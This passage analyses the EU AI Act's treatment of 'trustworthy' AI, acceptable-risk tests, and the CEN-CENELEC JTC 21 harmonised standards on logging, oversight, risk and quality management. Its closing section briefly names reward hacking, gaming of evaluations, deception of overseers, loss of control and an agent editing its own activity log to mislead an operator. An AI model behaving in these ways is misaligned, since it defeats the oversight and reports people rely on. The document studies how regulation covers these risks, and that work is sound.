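An auditor can check whether the company made this examination and what it did about the results. A company that never looked for a difference between men and women would struggle to show that it had complied. But if the company narrowed the gap from eight percentage points to five, the auditor could not tell from Article 10 whether that was enough. For comparison, US hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate here would have risen from 60% of the men's to 75%, which is still below that threshold. The EU's separate laws on discrimination at work also apply, whatever the company concludes about its data.

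Checking for ethnic bias is harder because the company may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts its use. The commentary *Article 10* explains that companies may use such data only when it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions are now in Article 4a.

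On human oversight, the guidelines called for people to be able to intervene. If 2,000 people apply for a job and the software shows the recruiter only the top 50, she can change the order of those 50 but can't notice a good candidate ranked 51st. To comply with Article 14, the company should probably let her search the other 1,950 applications and warn her not to assume the software has found everyone worth interviewing.

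The guidelines also said that people should be able to demand an explanation when AI significantly affects their lives. The information required by Article 13 goes mainly to the recruiter's employer, as instructions for use. A rejected applicant has to rely on Article 86, a later addition to the Act, which lets people ask the organisation that used the AI system to explain the system's role in certain decisions.

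Before selling hiring software, a company must write the technical documentation, check its own compliance without a notified body, sign the declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Some buyers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to Smuha, that duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so it applies to a public hospital but not to a private clothing chain.

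### How often the Act uses the word

Ho and Caals count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy" and related words in the Act. Their total includes "entrust", which has little to do with the quality of an AI system. Most uses of "trustworthy" and "trustworthiness" are in the recitals. "Trustworthy" appears five times in the first seven recitals, including once in the title of the 2019 guidelines. Ferrario notes that recitals 27 and 165 also refer to those guidelines. "Trustworthiness" appears in the recital that explains why high-risk systems need a conformity assessment.

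"Trustworthy" also appears in binding articles, but it creates no duty there. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the Act's purposes. In Article 95, the word appears in the reference to the ethics guidelines. Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems and their providers, do not use it. A regulator can therefore penalise the CV-screening company for having no logs or no risk management system, but not for selling "untrustworthy" software.

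The count is good evidence that trustworthiness is not a legal test in the Act, but it does not show whether the idea influenced the Act. Article 14 closely resembles the expert group's questions on oversight without ever using the word, and a word that appears often in the recitals can be a political slogan that changed nothing in the articles. Recitals do help courts interpret unclear terms, however, and a judge deciding what counts as an "appropriate" measure against bias might consult the one that lists the seven principles.

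The word may also last longer in the law than in policy debate, because the wording of Article 1 will stay until legislators amend it. In preliminary findings from EU texts of 2018 to 2025, Deoda and Natani observe that concepts such as "Trustworthy AI", "Safe AI" and "Green AI" emerged and then disappeared from discussion.

### Does "trustworthy" just mean "acceptably risky"?

Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's proposal conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks.

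1. The Commission wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more.
2. It hopes to achieve this by making AI trustworthy, and it requires conformity assessments to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".
3. At several critical points, the proposal judges AI by whether its risks are acceptable. It bans practices with "unacceptable" risks, requires residual risks to be "acceptable", and describes the mandatory requirements as a way to prevent "unacceptable" risks to public interests.
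4. In effect, then, a trustworthy system is one whose risks somebody has judged to be acceptable.
5. This judgement depends on values as well as technical knowledge, but the proposal leaves it mainly to AI developers.
6. Whether a system deserves trust also depends on continuing controls, on the institutions that use it, and on whether citizens can hold them to account.
7. Calling a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale is therefore a mistake, and could lead people to trust it more than they should.

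The step from the third point to the fourth is the weakest. A conformity assessment covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, including logs, documentation and human oversight. If the CV-screening company judged its residual risks acceptable but kept no logs, it would fail the assessment. Laux and colleagues could reply that logs are only a means of keeping risks acceptable, but the company must keep them even if it can show that its risks are low.

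The sixth point is right about trustworthiness but understates what the proposal required. The 2021 text already described risk management as a continuous process in Article 9, and it required providers to monitor their systems after sale. Ferrario adds that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act does not treat the CE mark as permanent, although providers again do much of the later checking themselves.

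The fifth point is much harder to answer. Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice it will usually be the provider, who wants to sell the product. Laux and colleagues call this approach "paternalistic" because experts decide which risks other people should bear. In the hiring example, neither the applicants nor an outside body has to agree that a five-point gap is acceptable. Where a notified body takes part, the provider pays it and can often choose it, so the notified body has a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business.

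The evidence that the label would mislead the public is thinner. Laux and colleagues found 541 papers in a search for research on trust and AI in the public sector, and analysed 71 of them, including 33 empirical ones. None of the studies in their final empirical sample had participants from the EU. They did find support for the view that people trust automated decisions more when a human remains involved, which raises the worry that a company could gain trust by adding a human reviewer who has almost no effect on the decisions. Openness meant to build trust can also reduce it. When the UK required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, public mistrust seemed to increase.

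*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* traces the idea of acceptability to the expert group's guidelines, which mention "unacceptable harm" and ethically "acceptable" trade-offs, and notes that the idea is absent from the White Paper. The medical devices regulation is a more likely source for Article 9, because the article's clause on residual risk closely follows the regulation's wording. The conflation of trustworthiness with acceptable risk may then be largely an accident of drafting, because the Commission explained the law in the language of trustworthiness and took its test for risk from a regulation written for products such as pacemakers. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* finds a related mismatch in the Act, which promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust.

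### The case for acceptable risk as a legal test

A law on risky products needs to set a point at which a company may stop reducing risk and start selling, because engineers can nearly always add another safeguard and no hiring system, human or automated, is free of error. The word "trustworthy" does not define that point. Under a test of acceptability, the company must at least list the remaining risks, compare them with a limit and record its reasons for a regulator to examine. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has set beforehand, so it cannot choose its pass mark after seeing the results.

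Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that judging acceptability involves values, but think that the law of negligence offers a workable method. Courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. Similarly, a maker can make an electrosurgical device safer in one respect by lowering its power, but below a certain level the device no longer works.

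The method is difficult to apply to fundamental rights. People disagree about how to weigh a fairer shortlist against a cheaper product, and the company has an interest in resolving doubts in its own favour. The expert group had also warned that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, which would answer much of Laux and colleagues' objection to leaving the decision with developers.

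### "As far as possible" or "reasonably"

The 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The phrase came from medical devices law, where it had already led to a dispute over a risk management standard. In 2010 the Commission objected to the standard because it allowed manufacturers to consider costs. ISO later clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

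Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, as a result, the association of notified bodies complained that it was unclear when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic calculations in a separate document. The current medical devices regulation softens the phrase by defining it as reducing risk without harming the balance of benefits and risks. The Commission copied the phrase into its AI proposal but left out the definition.

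A strict rule has some advantages. It makes clear to companies that the regulator will not tolerate careless cost-cutting, and it seems to avoid arguments about what a right is worth. But in practice manufacturers could show that they had done everything possible by meeting the "state of the art", which tends to mean good industry practice. For AI, that would make the largest companies' habits very influential. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

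They prefer the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may omit a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Parliament also wanted more explicit references to reasonableness, but got only part of what it asked for.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
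| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Remaining risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| People involved in risk reduction | Not specified | Experts and outside stakeholders, when relevant | Not specified |

The Act also limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The Council introduced this limit.

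It is still unclear how much a provider may consider cost. Suppose the CV-screening company could narrow the gap between men and women from eight points to five by spending €50,000 on better data, and from five points to 4.9 by spending another €2 million. If it had to reduce risk as far as possible regardless of cost, it would have to do both. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", it would have to do the first but could probably skip the second.

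The Act supports either reading. Both measures are technically feasible, and the limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate does not obviously help the company, since it can mitigate this one for €50,000. But Article 9 also requires measures to be "appropriate and targeted" and mentions an "appropriate balance" in implementing them. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* favours connecting acceptable residual risk with proportionality and "as low as reasonably practicable". That seems the more sensible reading, because the strict one would require the company to spend €2 million for an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point.

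Until a court decides, companies will probably look to the harmonised standards for an answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies are suited to provide one, because their committees consist largely of technology industry insiders and have little experience with human rights.

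## Writing the European standards, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act does not specify how accurate a high-risk system must be or how much risk may remain when it goes on sale. The Commission asked CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) to supply much of the detail. These two private organisations had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

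### The Commission's request

The Commission made its first formal request, M/593, in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the law. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) had presented the Act as part of a plan to make Europe "the global hub for trustworthy AI". A second request, M/613, replaced the first in June 2025, after CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" and the Act had its final wording. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects:

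- risk management;
- governance and quality of data sets;
- record-keeping through logs;
- transparency and information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- quality management, including monitoring after sale;
- conformity assessment.

Seven of the ten, from data sets to cybersecurity, go back to the 2020 White Paper, and the other three come from product-safety law.

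The Commission uses the word "trustworthiness" in one sentence of the 2025 request, where it asks for a single system of standards that will ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" and cover all the relevant articles. It does not define the word there, and a committee that covered the articles could reasonably claim to have met the request. Other instructions are much more exact. Standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, must not contradict the Act's definitions, and must state in Annex Z which legal requirements they leave uncovered.

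The Commission signed the request on 23 June 2025 and wanted all the standards by 31 August. It gave CEN and CENELEC two months to update their work programme, so the plan and the finished standards were due at about the same time. JTC 21 missed the deadline for all of them. The JRC, the Commission's research service, had already observed that members found it hard to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that in autumn 2025 the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's programme adopted two decisions to help the committee deliver the standards.

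### Why JTC 21 did not build on ISO's texts

JTC 21 is supposed to consider adopting international standards, including those of ISO's AI committee, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. It partly did so for logging, where its draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that Europe is adopting. But it declined to develop standards for risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO.

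Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC may base a harmonised standard on an ISO text only if the text is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. This condition accounts for much of the difficulty with risk management, because ISO and the Act define risk differently. ISO's general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

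Suppose a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating, a high-risk use under the Act. If the software wrongly flags 40 students and none of them is likely to sue, the risk to the company's objectives may be small, but the students are harmed just as much.

The Commission gave a similar reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, as a way to meet Article 17 on quality management. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, it reported "foundational differences" in the two management systems' concept of risk and purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of the consequences for individuals, so the contrast is less sharp than the Commission's wording suggests. But a company can conform to the standard while pursuing its own objectives, whereas Article 17 exists to make companies comply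 with the Act.

Trustworthiness presents a similar problem. ISO defines it by stakeholders' expectations, but a legal requirement applies regardless of what anyone expects. ISO and the Commission also define some of its component terms differently. In ISO's vocabulary, accuracy is closeness to the true or accepted values. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to understand it as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed, and not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy". JTC 21 could have tried to negotiate common definitions, but ISO's members outside Europe would have had little reason to write EU law into an international standard.

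### One project under three names

In 2023 JTC 21 called its main project in this area "AI trustworthiness characterisation". The name suggests a document that would describe the properties of trustworthy AI, much as ISO's vocabulary does. By 2024 the project was called the "AI trustworthiness framework", and the committee intended it as an entry point to its other standards. The committee then divided the framework into parts, the draft European standards prEN 18229-1 to 18229-3, which cover logging, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight.

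It is harder to establish where transparency went. In the risk management draft of May 2026, JTC 21 still cites Part 1 under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The draft of Part 1 from the same month is called only "Logging", and human oversight has become Part 3, so the longer title is out of date. (The page headers of Part 1 also give its number as 18226-1, which can't help anyone searching a catalogue.)

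None of the three parts now has transparency in its title. The remaining material on the subject seems to be in the clauses on documentation. Parts 1 and 3 and the cybersecurity draft each have a clause on instructions for use, and Part 3 also covers helping people interpret a system's outputs. Article 13 of the Act deals with these matters. The Commission asked for specifications that cover every element of Article 13, and will have to judge whether clauses spread over several documents do so.

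The drafts also depend on each other. A company that applies the risk management draft needs Part 1, which requires the risk management draft. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC are to avoid chains of references. The Commission had already raised the "interplay" between the standards in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They also found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

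### A title without a definition

JTC 21 defines 26 terms in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1, but "trustworthiness" is not one of them. About half come from the Act. The terms that matter most for the requirements concern harm and reconstructing events.

| Term | Definition in the logging draft, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights |
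| Hazard | A potential source of harm |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard |
| Traceability | The ability to trace an AI system and its history |

Under the notes to these definitions, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as harm only when it can affect someone's health or rights. Interference with a right counts even if the person never learns of it, so the exam company could not ignore a student who failed without knowing that software had flagged her. JTC 21 also notes that in product-safety standards "safety" usually means the absence of unacceptable risk, while here it means protection from harm.

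Another note explains what traceability means for Article 12, the Act's article on logs. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, then verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This tests conformity, but it would not establish whether the software was right about a particular student, because the approved version could accuse someone who had not cheated even when used as intended.

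An auditor could apply these definitions without deciding whether the system is trustworthy. Traceability entered the draft through Article 12, though it was already in the policy vocabulary because the expert group had listed it under transparency in 2019. The committee could have titled the draft "Logging for high-risk AI" without changing any of the four definitions.

### What a provider would have to log

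The main requirement in the draft closely follows the law. A provider must build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event is a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in a sensor reading, the accuracy of predictions, security status or data quality. An expected change that fails to occur is also an event, so the exam software should be able to record that a scheduled identity check did not take place.

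JTC 21 ties the logs to the purposes in Article 12. The right-hand column shows what the exam company could record for each.

| Purpose of the logs | Possible records for exam-monitoring software |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification | The model version, and any jump in the number of flags after an update |
| Monitoring after sale | The share of flags that supervisors reject each week |
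| Helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor it | Camera failures, and flags still waiting for review |
| Remote biometric identification | Not applicable, unless the software identifies people at a distance against a database |

The draft also follows the Act on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, with separate clauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review a match.

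The draft goes further than Article 12 by having the provider choose a level of traceability. The provider answers questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, and the answers determine which additional requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

This rule could be expensive for the exam company. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A student might discover the flag nine months after the exam, when a second university turns her down because of it, and by then she may have lost her place for good. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, nobody could reconstruct what happened. Keeping them longer means holding sensitive records about thousands of students who were never accused of anything, so the draft has clauses on protecting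 logs and on privacy.

A provider still has a good deal of discretion, because the question about irreversible harm arises only after it has identified a hazardous situation. A provider that never thought of a lost university place as a hazard would not apply the stricter rule. An auditor could challenge that omission, but only through the risk management standard.

### Four ways to intervene

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft has a clause on each of four functions for the person overseeing a system. The first three are named with verbs from Article 14 of the Act, and the fourth comes from the same article's provision on stopping a system safely.

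| Function | What it could mean in an online exam |
|---|---|
| Disregard | The supervisor ignores a flag when deciding whether a student cheated |
| Override | The supervisor replaces "suspected cheating" with "no cheating" in the record |
| Reverse | The supervisor undoes a step already taken, for example by reopening an exam that the software had ended |
| Safe state transition | The supervisor stops the analysis while the exam continues |

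The differences affect what a software designer has to build. A program that only displays flags needs no function to reverse anything, but one that locks a student out does, and it may also have to give back the lost time. A safe state is not always a shutdown, since a supervisor worried about one faulty flag would hesitate to press a stop button that ended the exam for everyone.

In its draft, JTC 21 sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The headings do not use the expert group's terms, such as "in the loop". The new categories are easier to relate to timing, and the draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Reviewing flags the next day might be enough for exam software but would be useless for a system that controls a machine.

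The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A test goes considerably further than the expert group's question about excessive reliance or the later duty in Article 14. The idea passed fairly clearly from the policy vocabulary into the law and then into the standard, although aviation researchers had studied the problem for decades.

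### Risk management without a risk limit

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (draft prEN 18228, 2026) is based on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". Its introduction and scope do not use the word "trustworthy". JTC 21 took the definition of "risk management" from a guide for writers of medical-device standards, and the definition of "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Other terms come from standards on quality management, software testing and social responsibility.

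The process sets out the steps of Article 9 in more detail and will be familiar to makers of medical equipment. After applying its controls, a provider evaluates the remaining risk both for each hazard and overall. JTC 21 added fundamental rights to the definition of harm and gave them a separate annex. Risks to the organisation itself are outside the scope, which is the clearest break with ISO's general approach.

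The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify any acceptable levels. Its wording is nearly the same as a sentence in ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Companies that hoped the harmonised standards would define when they could stop reducing risk will instead get a procedure for deciding that themselves.

The exam company might decide that one wrongful disqualification per 10,000 exams is acceptable. With 500,000 exams a year, that would be 50 students. A competitor of the same size might accept one in 1,000, or 500 students. The competitor would have to defend its figure with evidence and in light of the state of the art, but the figure would not exceed any limit in the standard. Two annexes give guidance on criteria for fundamental rights and on the evidence for them, but both are informative, so they contain no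 requirements.

JTC 21 can fairly cite the variety of high-risk systems, as ISO's drafters did for ISO/IEC 42001. But the comparison with medical devices is weaker than it looks. An outside body normally examines the manufacturer's work for all but the lowest-risk devices, while most providers of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including exam software, may check their own compliance.

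The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in a report covered by Euronews (2025), that the focus on process can be "unsatisfactory" because it makes outcomes harder to enforce. He also said that a CE mark will not guarantee that a system is free of bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes JTC 21's standards as oriented towards procedure and documentation. It proposes a benchmarking institute to supply more substantive standards, and the use of "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself.

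The risk management draft might not meet the Commission's own criteria. Under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should apply to the product rather than to a company's competence or resources. The draft has clauses on the duties of managers and the competence of staff. In fairness to JTC 21, the Act itself requires a risk management *system*, which is difficult to specify without saying what people in the company must do.

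### EN 18286, the first finished standard

JTC 21 completed its quality management standard, EN 18286, first. It adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

In its October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), JTC 21 describes quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. It could instead have chosen trustworthiness as the goal, or customer satisfaction, which is central to ISO 9001, ISO's general quality standard. The draft's clauses cover a strategy for regulatory compliance, management responsibility, design and development, data, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents and monitoring after sale. Annexes compare the clauses with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC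 42001, so a company certified to either can reuse some of its work.

The draft includes a clause on environmental sustainability and an informative annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system affects, neither of which one would expect from the Act's article on quality management. Both recall headings in the 2019 guidelines that the Act had left mainly to voluntary codes. The guidelines are a plausible source, but the Commission's request also mentions environmental protection and fundamental rights, and ISO now requires all its management system standards to address climate change.

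EN 18286 has a narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it announces that "This standard changes everything". The effect depends on the provisions listed in Annex ZA, and CEN-CENELEC singles out Article 17. A company that follows the standard gains no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or open to human oversight, because Articles 14 and 15 cover those properties.

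Even for Article 17, the legal position is slightly unclear. The 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the Commission evidently regards Article 17 as eligible too, since it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could provide a presumption for that article before rejecting it.

The other standards are at earlier stages.

| Document | Subject | Main provision supported | Stage |
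|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Public enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Public enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | Draft, published in Germany in August 2026 |
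| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Public enquiry draft, May 2026 |

JTC 21 followed the law closely in its cybersecurity draft. The clauses on measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cover data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For each, the draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The list of attacks and the five verbs come from Article 15(5). JTC 21 added a clause on threats to generative models and one on red-team testing, in which testers play the part of attackers. The introduction mentions trustworthiness once, as something that attacks can compromise alongside accuracy, robustness and security.

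### The new deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when only EN 18286 was finished and the Commission had not yet cited it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and exams. AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws has until August 2028. The regulation did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

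The extra time may still be tight. According to CEN's catalogue, JTC 21 was due to send the logging draft to public enquiry by February 2025 but sent it on 28 May 2026, and publication is now due on 30 May 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to cite a standard, providers will have about three more months before the rules apply. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, before the publication date, so the Commission may have to extend it.

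Providers have to comply whether or not the standards are ready. In February 2026 the Commission said it did not plan to write common specifications for the time being, but could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who writes the standards

People outside JTC 21 cannot find out whom most of its members work for. The committee's online platform names the national standards body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or clients. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or on whose behalf, without consent. The agendas and minutes are not public.

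Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies dominate the work. Its report found that 56% of the AI experts in France's national standards body, 50% in the United Kingdom's and 58% in the Netherlands' represented corporate interests. The Commission replied with a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

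Both sets of figures could be correct, because they describe different groups. The survey relied on experts' descriptions of themselves, and an "independent" consultant may have a technology company as a client. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send someone to only a few. The dispute would be much easier to settle if the experts' affiliations were public.

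The Commission considers a strong role for industry reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also points to the organisations it funds to represent other interests. Its yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI, average €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, received €1.65 million and leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as having contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS mostly follows the discussions without taking part.

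In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor such work in detail. In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

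The Commission answered that it monitors the work and has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. It accepted that the public may see a standard after citation, but argued that a draft has no legal effect and that disclosing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this view, people gain a right to read the text only once they can no longer influence it. They can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but without the minutes they cannot tell which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

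Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it does not apply to a disclosure rule, since a company's engineer could declare their employer and stay on the committee. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

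The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency, and made a series of suggestions, which do not bind the Commission or CEN and CENELEC. Her office published the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then, JTC 21 had already put its drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity out for comment.

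## Which safety properties the standards cover and which they miss

JTC 21's draft European standards are for products with a defined job, such as ranking job applicants or monitoring exams. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the AI Act, and in July 2025 independent experts completed a Code of Practice that spells out that chapter's obligations. The Code covers several dangers that the drafts leave out, but gives little detail on some properties that they treat thoroughly.

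### Eleven properties in five sets of texts

In the table below, "named" means that a text lists or discusses a property. "Required" means that anyone who claims to follow the text must do something about it. "Required with a test" means that they must also measure or evaluate it, though the text may not set a pass mark. The AI Act column covers the rules on high-risk systems, and the Code's column covers the rules on general-purpose models.

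| Property | EU guidelines | ISO | NIST framework and profile | AI Act and draft standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Named | Named | Named | Required with a test | Named |
| Cybersecurity | Named | Named | Named | Required with a test | Required with a test |
| Bias | Named | Named | Named | Required | Named |
| Transparency | Named | Required | Named | Required | Required |
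| Human oversight | Named | Named | Named | Required with a test | Named |
| Ability to shut down | Named | Named | Named | Required | Named |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons | Named | – | Named | – | Required with a test |
| Deceptive behaviour towards overseers | – | – | Draft only | – | Named |
| Pursuit of unintended goals | Draft only | Named | Draft only | – | Named |
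| Gaming of evaluations | – | – | – | – | Required |
| Loss of control | Named | – | – | – | Required with a test |

The EU guidelines and NIST's framework are voluntary, so nothing in their columns can rank higher than "named", although NIST suggests tests for many properties. Signing the Code is also voluntary, but companies that sign commit to its measures.

The AI Act is rated only "required" on bias because Article 10 mainly requires companies to examine their data sets, not to measure how the finished system treats different groups. ISO's one "required" rating comes from a control in ISO/IEC 42001 on information for users, but organisations can exclude that control.

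The EU guidelines mentioned dangerous capabilities only briefly, when they advised developers to consider "dual-use" applications. They also warned against AI that deceives or manipulates its users, but that warning is about what developers choose to build and doesn't cover a model that misleads its own developers.

The "draft only" cells are the most relevant to the influence of the word "trustworthy", because they mark problems that the drafters evidently considered while writing about trustworthy AI and then removed. One marks the expert group's account of how an AI system could lose its alignment, which the group cut from the final guidelines. NIST's April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile listed mis-specified goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors" by AI systems, but the final version left out both.

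ISO's Technical Report on functional safety discusses "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unwanted way to score well on its goal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. Because the document is a Technical Report, it cannot require anyone to prevent reward hacking. Whether ISO leaves out loss of control is debatable, since a 2024 specification covers controllability, which is closely related.

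### Overriding and handing over control

In May 2024 the OECD added control to its principle on robustness, security and safety. If an AI system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", people should be able to override, repair or decommission it safely. The 2019 text had mentioned human oversight only as a safeguard for human-centred values. The new text also mentions misuse and use outside the intended purpose. The OECD made these changes while keeping the word "trustworthy", so the word evidently did not prevent them. But the principle applies only "as appropriate", and it includes no test for whether an override works.

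ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in the same year, is much more technical. It sets out a framework for the controllability of automated AI systems, covering whether an operator can observe a system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, how control passes between machine and human, how much time and other resources the transfer takes, and how to verify and validate all this. For example, a remote operator who takes over a delivery robot at a crossing needs to know whether its wheels are locked and how many seconds she has, both of which engineers can measure.

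The approach suits machines that report their state accurately. If a software agent edited its own activity log, the operator would have wrong information about its state, and a handover that worked in every test could then fail. TS 8200 is a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements, but a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without using it.

### From the Bletchley summit to "systemic risk"

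The Code's vocabulary comes from the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It concentrated on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration also called for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", so it treated safety and trustworthiness as compatible.

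Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own, which it later renamed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

EU legislators reached their compromise on the AI Act five weeks after Bletchley. They called the dangers of the most capable models "systemic risk", a term already used in financial regulation and in the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

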